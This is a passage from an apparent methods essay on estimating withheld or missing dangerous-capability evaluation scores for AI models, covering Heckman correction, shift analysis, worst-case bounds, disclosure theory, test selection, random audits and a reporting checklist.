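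Z is the instrument, a variable that affects whether a result is published but not the result itself. Suppose two groups of models have the same inputs and the same true average of 40. An outside rule (Z) leads developers to publish 80% of results in the first group and 50% in the second, always hiding the highest. With σ = 10, the published averages are 36.5 and 32. The λ values are 0.35 and 0.80, so the average falls by 4.5 points as λ rises by 0.45, which gives a coefficient of −10. Adding 10 × 0.35 to the first average and 10 × 0.80 to the second gives 40 for both groups.

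Without Z, λ is a function of X alone, and over much of its range it is close to a straight line. The regression then can't be used to determine whether published scores flatten out because ability levels off or because developers withhold the highest scores. Only the assumption that the errors are exactly normal separates the two explanations, and nobody has a good reason to believe they are exactly normal.

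Small tables give imprecise estimates even with a perfect instrument. The coefficient's true size is 10, but if the two groups above had 40 models each, the 95% interval for that size would run from about 2 to 18. The implied error for a withheld model in the half-published group could then be anywhere from 3 to 29 points.

### Instruments for AI evaluations

A test's release date seems a natural candidate, because a developer can't include a test in its launch documents before the test exists, but within a single column the date is the same for every model. The time between the test's release and the model's does vary within a column, but only with the model's own release date, which is closely related to capability. Pooling several tests gives the test dates some variation. Even then, evaluators tend to write new tests because models have mastered the old ones, and answers to an old test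 may have leaked into training data and raised the scores.

The length of an outside evaluator's access to a model is another candidate. A team with one week may not finish a long cyber evaluation that a team with three weeks would complete. However, a hurried team also elicits less of the model's capability, so a shorter window lowers the score as well as the chance of getting one. A developer worried about the results might also grant less time.

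The deeper flaw in both candidates is that they mostly affect whether anybody runs the test. Suppose evaluators with short windows run the exploit test on 50% of models and those with long windows on 90%, and developers then withhold every score higher than predicted. The published scores would average 8 points too low in both groups. Because Heckman's method relies on a difference between the groups, it would indicate that nothing was withheld. To detect withholding, an instrument has to change developers' willingness to publish a result they already have. If developers instead skip tests because they expect bad results, a change in the cost of testing can work, since it alters decisions that depend on capability.

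Changes in the law come closer to being a valid instrument. California's disclosure law, in force since January 2026, should have led developers to publish some results they would otherwise have withheld. But models also improved between 2025 and 2026, so a comparison over time needs good input scores to separate the law's effect from that improvement. Contracts that let an evaluator publish without the developer's approval could also serve as an instrument, but developers choose which contracts to sign, and those with reassuring models may sign more readily. The cleanest instrument would be an audit that obliged randomly chosen developers to publish.

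### Howe's experiments

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the correction on artificial data with known true answers. Each run started with 2,000 data points, about half of them visible. The chance of seeing a point depended on its input, on an instrument and on a hidden factor correlated with the outcome. Howe then checked how often intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so, only in the regions where points were rarely visible.

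The ordinary method was an ensemble of five neural networks, which uses their disagreement as one measure of uncertainty. Howe also tried reweighting, which gives extra weight to the kinds of points that seldom appear. The reweighting was ideal because Howe supplied the exact probability of seeing each point, which no real analyst would know. The table shows the results when the hidden factor's correlation with the outcome was 0.9. Its last column rescales Howe's errors to a residual spread of 10 points.

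| Method | Instrument | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Yes | 64.4% | 8.8 |
| Ensemble with ideal reweighting | Yes | 43.1% | 13.6 |
| Two-step correction | Yes | 88.9% | Below 0.1 |
| Two-step correction | No | 40.3% | 15.6 |
| Both equations fitted together | No | 84.7% | 11.6 |

The networks in the ordinary ensemble all learned the same biased relation, so their predictions agreed and did not reveal the bias. Reweighting made the problem worse. Where few points appear, those that do are the most unusual, and reweighting gives them more influence on the networks. For evaluations, this would mean putting extra weight on the few highly capable models whose exploit scores were low enough to publish.

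The last row shows why a method shouldn't be judged by coverage alone. Fitting both equations together without an instrument gave intervals that contained the truth 84.7% of the time, but only because they were very wide. The point estimates were still far off, and the estimated correlation was 0.14 when the true value was 0.9.

These experiments favour the correction because the errors were normal, as the method assumes, and there were 2,000 points, far more than any dangerous-capability table has. Howe also tested the methods on real data about California house prices and wine quality, after hiding rows by a known rule and adding an artificial instrument. The two-step correction had the lowest calibration error (roughly, the mismatch between stated and actual confidence) of the methods an analyst could use in practice. Its error was 0.051 on houses and 0.138 on wine, against 0.201 and 0.223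 for the ordinary ensemble. No method reached 90% coverage in the rarely seen regions.

Howe then fitted Heckman's model, without an instrument, to real benchmark tables from Papers with Code, a now-closed site that collected results from machine-learning papers. Each fit predicted a method's score on one dataset from its scores on others, and modelled which scores the papers reported. Eight of the 13 fits were degenerate, meaning that the estimated correlation reached its limit of plus or minus 1, a common sign that the data can't determine the answer. The other five differed in sign. The correlation of 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition datasets would mean that researchers preferred to report surprisingly good results, while the −0.90 for machine translation would mean that they preferred to report surprisingly bad ones, which is hard to believe. Howe presents the exercise as a caution.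 The data didn't involve dangerous capabilities, but an analyst with an ordinary score table and no instrument should expect the same trouble.

### Shift the estimate until the conclusion changes

In a shift analysis, the analyst adds a stated number of points, δ, to the estimate for a missing score and increases δ step by step until the conclusion changes. Readers can then judge whether a shift of that size is plausible. The method needs no instrument because it doesn't try to estimate the amount of withholding.

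The new model in the invented score table had an estimated exploit score of 46. Suppose the safety threshold is 60 and true scores scatter around the estimate with a standard deviation of 10.

| Shift δ | Estimate | Chance that the score is 60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 8% |
| 4 | 50 | 16% |
| 8 | 54 | 27% |
| 14 | 60 | 50% |
| 16 | 62 | 58% |

A shift of 14 points would bring the estimate to the threshold. If developers publish half of their results, the gap formula gives a shift that large only when ρ is about 0.88 or higher, so the results would have to explain at least about three-quarters of the variation in developers' reluctance to publish. A regulator who finds that far-fetched could conclude that the model is probably below the threshold.

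However, "probably below" is a weak standard for a dangerous capability. If the regulator wants no more than a 10% chance that the model is at or above 60, a shift of just over 1 point would overturn the conclusion, and even mild selection would produce a shift that large. The analyst should therefore decide on the exact conclusion, including the tolerable risk, before working out what shift would overturn it.

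Other models in the table may also have withheld scores, and shifting the values filled in for them moves the fitted line. If a share m of otherwise similar models have withheld target scores, and the analyst fills in each one with the predicted score plus δ, the line rises by about m × δ. With half withheld and a δ of 16, it rises by 8. This matches the derivation, where the correction was 8 for an untested model and 16 for a model whose score was withheld.

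The size of the shift should be based on evidence where possible. If outside evaluators' scores on omitted tests have been about 8 points higher than predicted, 8 is a reasonable central value, and the analyst should also try a larger shift. Scores near 0 or 100 are better shifted on the logit scale, so that the result stays within the test's range.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, apply similar reasoning to a company that tests several private variants of a model and submits the best. Outsiders don't know how many variants the company tested, so they calculate how many it would take for a published lead to stop being statistically significant. They examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In 391 cases, the lead wasn't significant even if the company had tested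 only one variant. One of the remaining leads stopped being significant once they assumed three or more variants, while a lead from a later version of the leaderboard stayed significant under every adjustment they showed.

How far the estimate moves depends on how similar the variants' errors are, because near-identical variants give a company few extra chances of a lucky score. In one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, but 0.46 for the overall score that decides the ranking. With a standard deviation of 10 points, publishing only the best of 27 independent results (or the lowest, for a dangerous capability) creates a 20-point error. That error falls to about 15 points at a correlation of 0.46 and about 6 at 0.90.

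### Worst-case bounds

A more cautious approach, associated with the economist Charles Manski, assumes only that the missing scores lie within the test's range. The analyst calculates the estimate with every missing score set to the lowest possible score, then with every one set to the highest.

Suppose 20 comparable models took an exploit test scored from 0 to 100. Developers published 15 results, which average 40, and withheld five. The average over all 20 models is 30 if the withheld scores are all 0, and 55 if they are all 100. Two of the published scores are at or above a threshold of 60, so between 10% and 35% of the models have reached it. These limits hold whether or not errors are normally distributed, and whatever the developers' motives were.

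The bounds for a single withheld score are 0 and 100, so they are useful to a regulator only with an added assumption. The advantage of the method is that it makes the effect of each assumption visible. If withheld results are on average at least as high as published ones, the lower limit for the average rises from 30 to 40. If the five developers have also stated, under a legal duty to be truthful, that their models scored below 70, the upper limit falls from 55 to 47.5. That statement does not narrow the bounds on the share of models above 60, because all five could have scored between 60 and 70. A statement that they scored below 60 would put the share at exactly 10%, but that figure would depend entirely on trusting the developers.

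Shift analysis is usually more informative for one model, while worst-case bounds suit claims about a group of models with few missing results. Neither method gives the probability that a developer is hiding something, though economists who study disclosure have a theory about that.

### When silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. A seller with even three apples would get a higher price by saying "at least three" than by staying silent, so buyers should conclude from silence that the box is empty. A seller who understands this reveals the exact number. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

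A developer wants readers to believe that its model scored low on a dangerous-capability test. If readers assume that an unpublished score is average, every developer with a below-average score gains by publishing. The scores that remain unpublished are then above average, so readers revise their estimate upwards, which gives the developers with the next-lowest scores a reason to publish. Eventually every developer publishes, except perhaps one whose model scored 100. On this argument, an analyst should replace a missing score with the highest possible one.

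The conclusion needs strong conditions. Buyers must know that the seller has counted the apples, and in Grossman's basic case anyone can check a claim at no cost. Developers often don't meet the first condition, because they may never have run the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed what happens when managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts and outsiders can't tell whether they have any information. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, illustrate the idea with a doctoral student who doesn't mention a journal's response to a paper. The journal may have rejected the paper or not yet answered, or the student may never have submitted it. Employers can't assume a rejection, so students with rejections can hide among the others.

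The theory also gives a number for how bad silence is. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate the equation behind Dye's result. Rewritten for a developer that wants a low score, and with no cost of publishing, it is

q(t − μ) = (1 − q) ∫ P(Y > y) dy,

where the integral runs from t upwards. Here q is the chance that no result exists, and μ is the score that the analyst would predict without considering the silence. The unknown t has two meanings. It is the score above which a developer withholds, and it is also the best estimate for a silent model. The two must be equal, because a developer whose score is exactly t gains nothing either way. The left side measures how far silence overstates the scores of models that nobody tested, and the right side measures how far it understates the hidden ones.

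With a prediction of 46 and a normal spread of 10 points, the equation gives these values.

| Chance that no result exists | Best estimate for a silent model | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 28% |
| 25% | 51 | 47% |
| 10% | 55 | 62% |
| 1% | 63 | 81% |

In the top row, 72% of silent developers have no result, and their models average 46. The other 28% are hiding results that average about 56. The average across all silent developers is 49, so silence raises the estimate by only 3 points. The estimate reaches the threshold of 60 only when the chance that no result exists is about 2.5% or less.

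Knowing whether a test took place is therefore valuable. If a developer's own safety framework requires the exploit test before release, or its system card mentions running the test without giving a score, the chance that no result exists is close to zero and silence is alarming. If the developer has never described a dangerous-capability test, silence is only slightly bad news, though the model may still be dangerous. A regulator could make silence far more informative by requiring developers to list the tests they ran.

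Developers can also have other reasons not to publish, for example when a detailed result would help attackers or competitors. Developers with nothing alarming to hide may then stay silent too, but silence still suggests a higher score than predicted. If every developer has a result, and each dislikes publishing as much as having readers add 5 points to their estimate, the full equation implies that about 13% stay silent, with scores averaging 16 points above prediction. If the strength of these other reasons varies and outsiders can't observe it, some developers will publish bad news while others hide good news. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial number of negative surprises among companies' earnings forecasts, which the classic models rule out. AI developers also sometimes publish alarming results, as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.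 The values in the table are therefore a guide to the effect of silence under one simple motive, and the adjustment should be smaller for a developer with a record of publishing bad results.

Developers usually choose which test to run as well as whether to publish the result. DeMarzo and colleagues found that sellers who can make both choices are likely to favour simple pass/fail tests and set the pass mark too low, when buyers learn which test was used only if the seller reveals the result. A minimum standard set by a regulator makes the results more informative. A system card that reports only that a model stayed below the company's own threshold is giving a pass/fail result. If that threshold corresponds to a known score, the analyst should treat it as an upper bound on the model's score.

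Real readers are more trusting than the rational reader described so far. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player held information and chose whether to show it to another. The informed players showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they predicted the other players' guesses accurately. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Regulators seldom get such feedback, since a withheld evaluation may never come to light.

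System cards report many results at once, which may make readers' mistakes harder to correct. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders disclosed more bad news when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders expected readers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one of the two, but readers did not become more sceptical. If developers learn this, they could use a system card with nine reassuring scores and one blank to make a model look safer than the evidence supports. Analysts can protect themselves by deciding what estimate to give a blank before they read the rest of the card.

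## Decide which missing evaluation to run next

An evaluator with access to a model can measure some of its missing scores instead of estimating them, but seldom has the budget to run every test. If evaluators run only the tests they expect to be alarming, their results will be as unrepresentative as a developer's selective ones, and later estimates of the model's capability will be too high rather than too low.

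### Greedy selection

Greedy selection builds a small set of tests one at a time. The evaluator takes a table of existing scores, hides all but one test's scores for each model and predicts the hidden ones. After trying every test, the evaluator selects the one that leaves the smallest error, then adds the best second test, and continues until the budget runs out.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used greedy selection with BenchPress, their matrix-completion method, to choose five benchmarks. It chose GPQA Diamond (science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles), with a median prediction error of 3.93 points. When they allowed only 25 cheap benchmarks, it chose GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (coding), MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (both mathematics), and the error rose to 4.55 points. Greedy selection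 can miss a better combination because it never drops an earlier choice, but trying all 53,130 sets of five cheap benchmarks reduced the error only to about 4.47 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that these figures don't show how well a fixed set of five would predict new models. They chose the benchmarks and measured the error on the same table, so the sets partly fit patterns specific to that table. As in their test on newer models, they also counted known scores as predictions with zero error. Five benchmarks can supply at most 420 of the table's 2,604 scores, or 16%. At that maximum, 3.93 would be only about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict. Counting zeros also favours popular benchmarks, since each known score adds a zero.

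Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, ran a stricter test, choosing benchmarks on nine-tenths of the models and predicting the scores of the rest. Smola compared several rules for choosing. Mutual information, a rule borrowed from the problem of where to place sensors, picks the tests whose scores carry the most information about the unselected ones. Facility location tries to give every test in the table a close stand-in among the chosen ones, by maximising

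Σ_j max r_ij, with the maximum taken over the chosen tests i,

where r_ij is the correlation between tests i and j, and negative correlations count as 0. Yao and colleagues had used this rule in *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), where four of the 57 subjects in the MMLU knowledge test were enough to predict the rest with an R-squared above 0.9.

An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended choosing tests by mutual information. Smola dropped the recommendation after finding that it depended on how rounding errors had broken a tie in a rival method. Mutual information tends to pick first the test that the others predict best, which may not predict the others well. On a table merged from nine leaderboards, it usually picked a chat benchmark first. By Smola's estimate, the other tests explained 95% of the variation in that benchmark, but the benchmark alone predicted them with an R-squared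 of only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for an astronomy test.

The next table gives the R-squared on new models after choosing five tests. The "least expected error" rule adds whichever test should most reduce the squared error if the estimated correlations are right. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's greedy rule is equivalent to this one when used with Smola's linear predictor.

| Scores | Facility location | Least expected error | Mutual information | Random choice |
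|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| Nine merged leaderboards, 118 models | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.563 |
| Early BenchPress table, 83 models | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | 0.120 |

On the BenchPress table, no rule was significantly better than choosing at random. The least-expected-error rule should have reached 0.76 according to its estimated correlations, but it did worse than guessing the average. Too few models had taken the same tests to show which tests predicted others well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that greedy sets clearly beat random ones, but they measured this on the same table they had used to choose the sets. Smola used a smaller version of the table and a different predictor, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, an evaluator with a sparse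 table shouldn't expect a selection rule to help much.

Smola also found that a set of benchmarks chosen without considering a particular group of tests predicts scores on that group no better than a random set does. Five benchmarks that accurately predict a model's mathematics and coding scores may therefore predict its exploit-writing scores poorly. The evaluator should at least measure the prediction error on the dangerous-capability tests separately.

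### Choosing when a threshold matters

A regulator usually wants to know whether a model has reached a safety threshold, and the test that most reduces the average error may not be the best one for answering that question. In this invented example, an evaluator can run only some of three missing tests. The errors are normally distributed, with the standard deviations shown.

| Missing test | Estimate | Standard deviation | Threshold | Chance of reaching it | Cost | Chance per $1,000 |
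|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit writing | 46 | 10 | 60 | 8% | $8,000 | 1.0% |
| Virology | 52 | 4 | 60 | 2.3% | $1,000 | 2.3% |
| Self-replication | 20 | 20 | 60 | 2.3% | $8,000 | 0.3% |

An evaluator trying to reduce the error would start with self-replication, which has the least certain estimate. If failing to notice that the model has reached a threshold would be equally bad for all three capabilities, the virology test is the best value. The reason a score is missing can also change which test should come first. If the developer probably withheld its exploit score, and the evaluator raises that estimate by 8 points to allow for this, the chance of reaching the threshold becomes 27%, or 3.4% per $1,000, and the exploit test should come first.

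An evaluation's length also matters when the goal is to predict a whole table. Limited to 1% of MMLU's questions, Smola's facility-location rule reached an R-squared of 0.836 when it weighed each subject's benefit against its length, and 0.373 when it ignored length.

There is also a reason not to spend everything on tests near the expected score. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a theoretical model in which danger lies on a single scale and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests can miss a capability but never report one that isn't there, so the estimate is a lower bound. If the model's true level is t, the chance of detecting level y or higher is

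1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from y to t and r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u. Take a threshold of 60 and a model whose true level is 80. If none of the tests covers levels above 60, r is 0 throughout that range and the evaluator can't detect the crossing, however good the easier tests are. A sensitivity of 0.05 per point would give a 63% chance. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current estimated frontier with tests for more severe capabilities.

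### When a prediction looks reliable

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also built a reliability score to show which predictions an evaluator can trust. It measures how much a prediction changes when BenchPress uses a different penalty, and how far that prediction is from those of 12 other versions and methods. It also measures how well the table supports the prediction, using evidence such as how many scores the model and the test have, how widely scores on the test vary, and how similar the closest other model and test are. A small neural network learns from hidden scores how large the error usually is for each combination of these measurements.

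Predictions that rank as more trustworthy on the score are more accurate. The median error was 1.83 points for the most trusted fifth and 3.10 for the most trusted 60%, compared with 4.6 for all predictions. For a commercial benchmark, this could be a good enough reason to skip a test.

It is a much weaker reason to skip a dangerous-capability test. The reliability score estimates the size of the error but not its direction. An evaluator who weighs only costs should skip a test if

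chance of reaching the threshold × cost of missing it < cost of the test.

In the example, the exploit test costs $8,000 and the model has an 8% chance of crossing the threshold, so skipping the test makes sense only if a missed crossing would cost less than about $100,000. If a missed crossing would cost 10,000 times as much as the test, the chance would have to be below 0.01% to justify skipping it, and a table of 84 models is too small to establish a probability that low.

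The reliability score is also learned only from published results. If developers withhold high scores, the prediction methods may all give similar estimates that are too low, as the neural networks in Howe's experiments did.

Another problem is that predictions tend to be more accurate on tests where models score alike. If all the earlier scores on AISI's Zero Energy network were zero, for example, a prediction of zero for GPT-6 Astra might well have received a high reliability score. A high score is therefore not enough to rule out a dangerous capability, though a low one is still a good reason to run the test sooner.

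### Leave some tests to chance

An evaluator who always follows a rule, even a sensible one, learns nothing about the models that the rule excludes. Choosing some tests at random avoids this problem. The evaluator gives every missing test a probability above zero, records the probabilities, and then draws at random. Analysts then know why a score is missing, and can correct for the unequal probabilities by weighting each result by 1 divided by its probability.

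For example, 20 models take a screening test. The evaluator runs the full test on all 12 that pass the screen, and they average 60. The evaluator also draws two of the other eight at random, and these score 10 and 65. Each of the two had a one-in-four chance, so each stands for four models, and the estimated average for all 20 is

(12 × 60 + 4 × 10 + 4 × 65)/20 = 51.

The plain average of the 14 results would have been about 57. An estimate that depends so heavily on two draws is imprecise, but the 65 is useful in itself because it shows that the screen can miss a capable model. If only one of the eight models were this capable, two draws would include it 25% of the time. Over five such rounds, each with one such model among eight, the chance of drawing at least one would be 76%.

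The random draw can also serve as the instrument that Heckman's correction needs. But it can reveal withholding only if the results of the selected evaluations have to be published, not just the tests run.

If every result drawn for audit is published, the analyst can detect withholding without Heckman's method by comparing audited results with voluntary ones. In the earlier example where developers withheld the upper half of the scores, the voluntary results were 8 points too low on average. With 20 voluntary results, about 16 audited ones would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Getting that many from a single exploit test might take years, so combining audits of several tests makes sense. If some developers refuse, the draw can still be an instrument, as long as it changes what the others publish.

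The evaluator should fix the probabilities and make the draw before anyone knows the results, and should not redraw if the outcome is inconvenient. The developer should finish the model before the draw, because otherwise it could train a version specially for the audit.

### Correct the predictions with a random sample

An evaluator who can't run a whole test may be able to run part of it. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions that are informative about the full score but don't duplicate one another, then predict that score by regression. Their predictions had consistently smaller errors than those of earlier methods, except when data were very scarce. Data on dangerous-capability tests are usually scarce. Zhang and colleagues also found that regressions from a sample of questions can fail badly on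 models stronger than those used to fit them.

A random sample of questions is safer, because the evaluator can use it to check and correct the predictions. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, have a new model answer a random share of the questions and use matrix completion to predict its score on every question from other models' answers. Their basic estimate of the full score uses the same correction as the method that held up on stronger models in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In a simpler form, it is

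average prediction for all questions + average of (score − prediction) for the questions run.

They hide the new model's answers in batches while making the predictions, so that no prediction uses the answer that will later check it.

Suppose the new model tries 100 problems drawn at random from a test of 1,000 exploit problems and solves 42%. The predicted solve rates average 33% for those 100 and 30% for the whole test, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the test as a whole. The estimate for the whole test is therefore 30 + (42 − 33) = 39%. Worse predictions would make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

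Fisch and colleagues tested the method on five datasets covering tasks such as translation and coding. Their 90% intervals contained the true score about 90% of the time. When the model answered only a small share of the questions, the intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than those from the sample alone. Filling the gaps without the correction did not give valid intervals.

An evaluator could sample whole evaluations instead of questions, but this would change what the method estimates. The correction applies to an average, so it can't recover one particular missing score. Sampling models on one test is more useful than sampling tests for one model, because low biology scores could offset a dangerous cyber score in one model's average.

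Suppose 40 models lack an exploit score. An evaluator tests ten of them, chosen at random, and their scores average 6 points above the predictions. Adding 6 points to the other 30 predictions corrects their average, though any single prediction could still be far off. The analyst can also use the measured 6-point difference in the shift analysis instead of an assumed one.

The sample is much smaller than in CollabEval, whose guarantees depend on having many questions. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the 6-point correction runs from about −1 to 13. An evaluator might also give models different chances, for example because some cost more to test. The corrected average for N models is then

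(1/N) × [sum of all predictions + sum of (score − prediction)/π over the models tested],

where π is each model's recorded probability. Without those probabilities, nobody can make this correction later.

### A reporting checklist

The STREAM standard covers how developers describe the tests they report. Estimating a missing score also requires a record of the tests that have no published result. For each model, the developer or evaluator should list:

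1. Tests planned, with the version of each test and the date of the plan. A later reader can then distinguish a dropped test from one that nobody considered.
2. Tests run, including partial runs, repeats and runs on earlier checkpoints.
3. Tests skipped, with the reason. If a related model's score served as a proxy, the record should name that model.
4. Results withheld, with the reason and the date of the decision. A decision made before the result existed can't have depended on it.
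5. The trigger for each test, such as a cut-off, a time limit or a request from a regulator. If someone overrode the rule, the record should explain why.
6. The screening results behind each decision, including private scores, checkpoint scores and scores that fell short of the cut-off. If these are too sensitive to publish, a regulator can hold them.
7. The random draws, with the full list of candidates, the probability for each, the date and the outcome. The record should include any drawn test that the developer refused or the evaluator failed to finish, because those gaps are no longer random.
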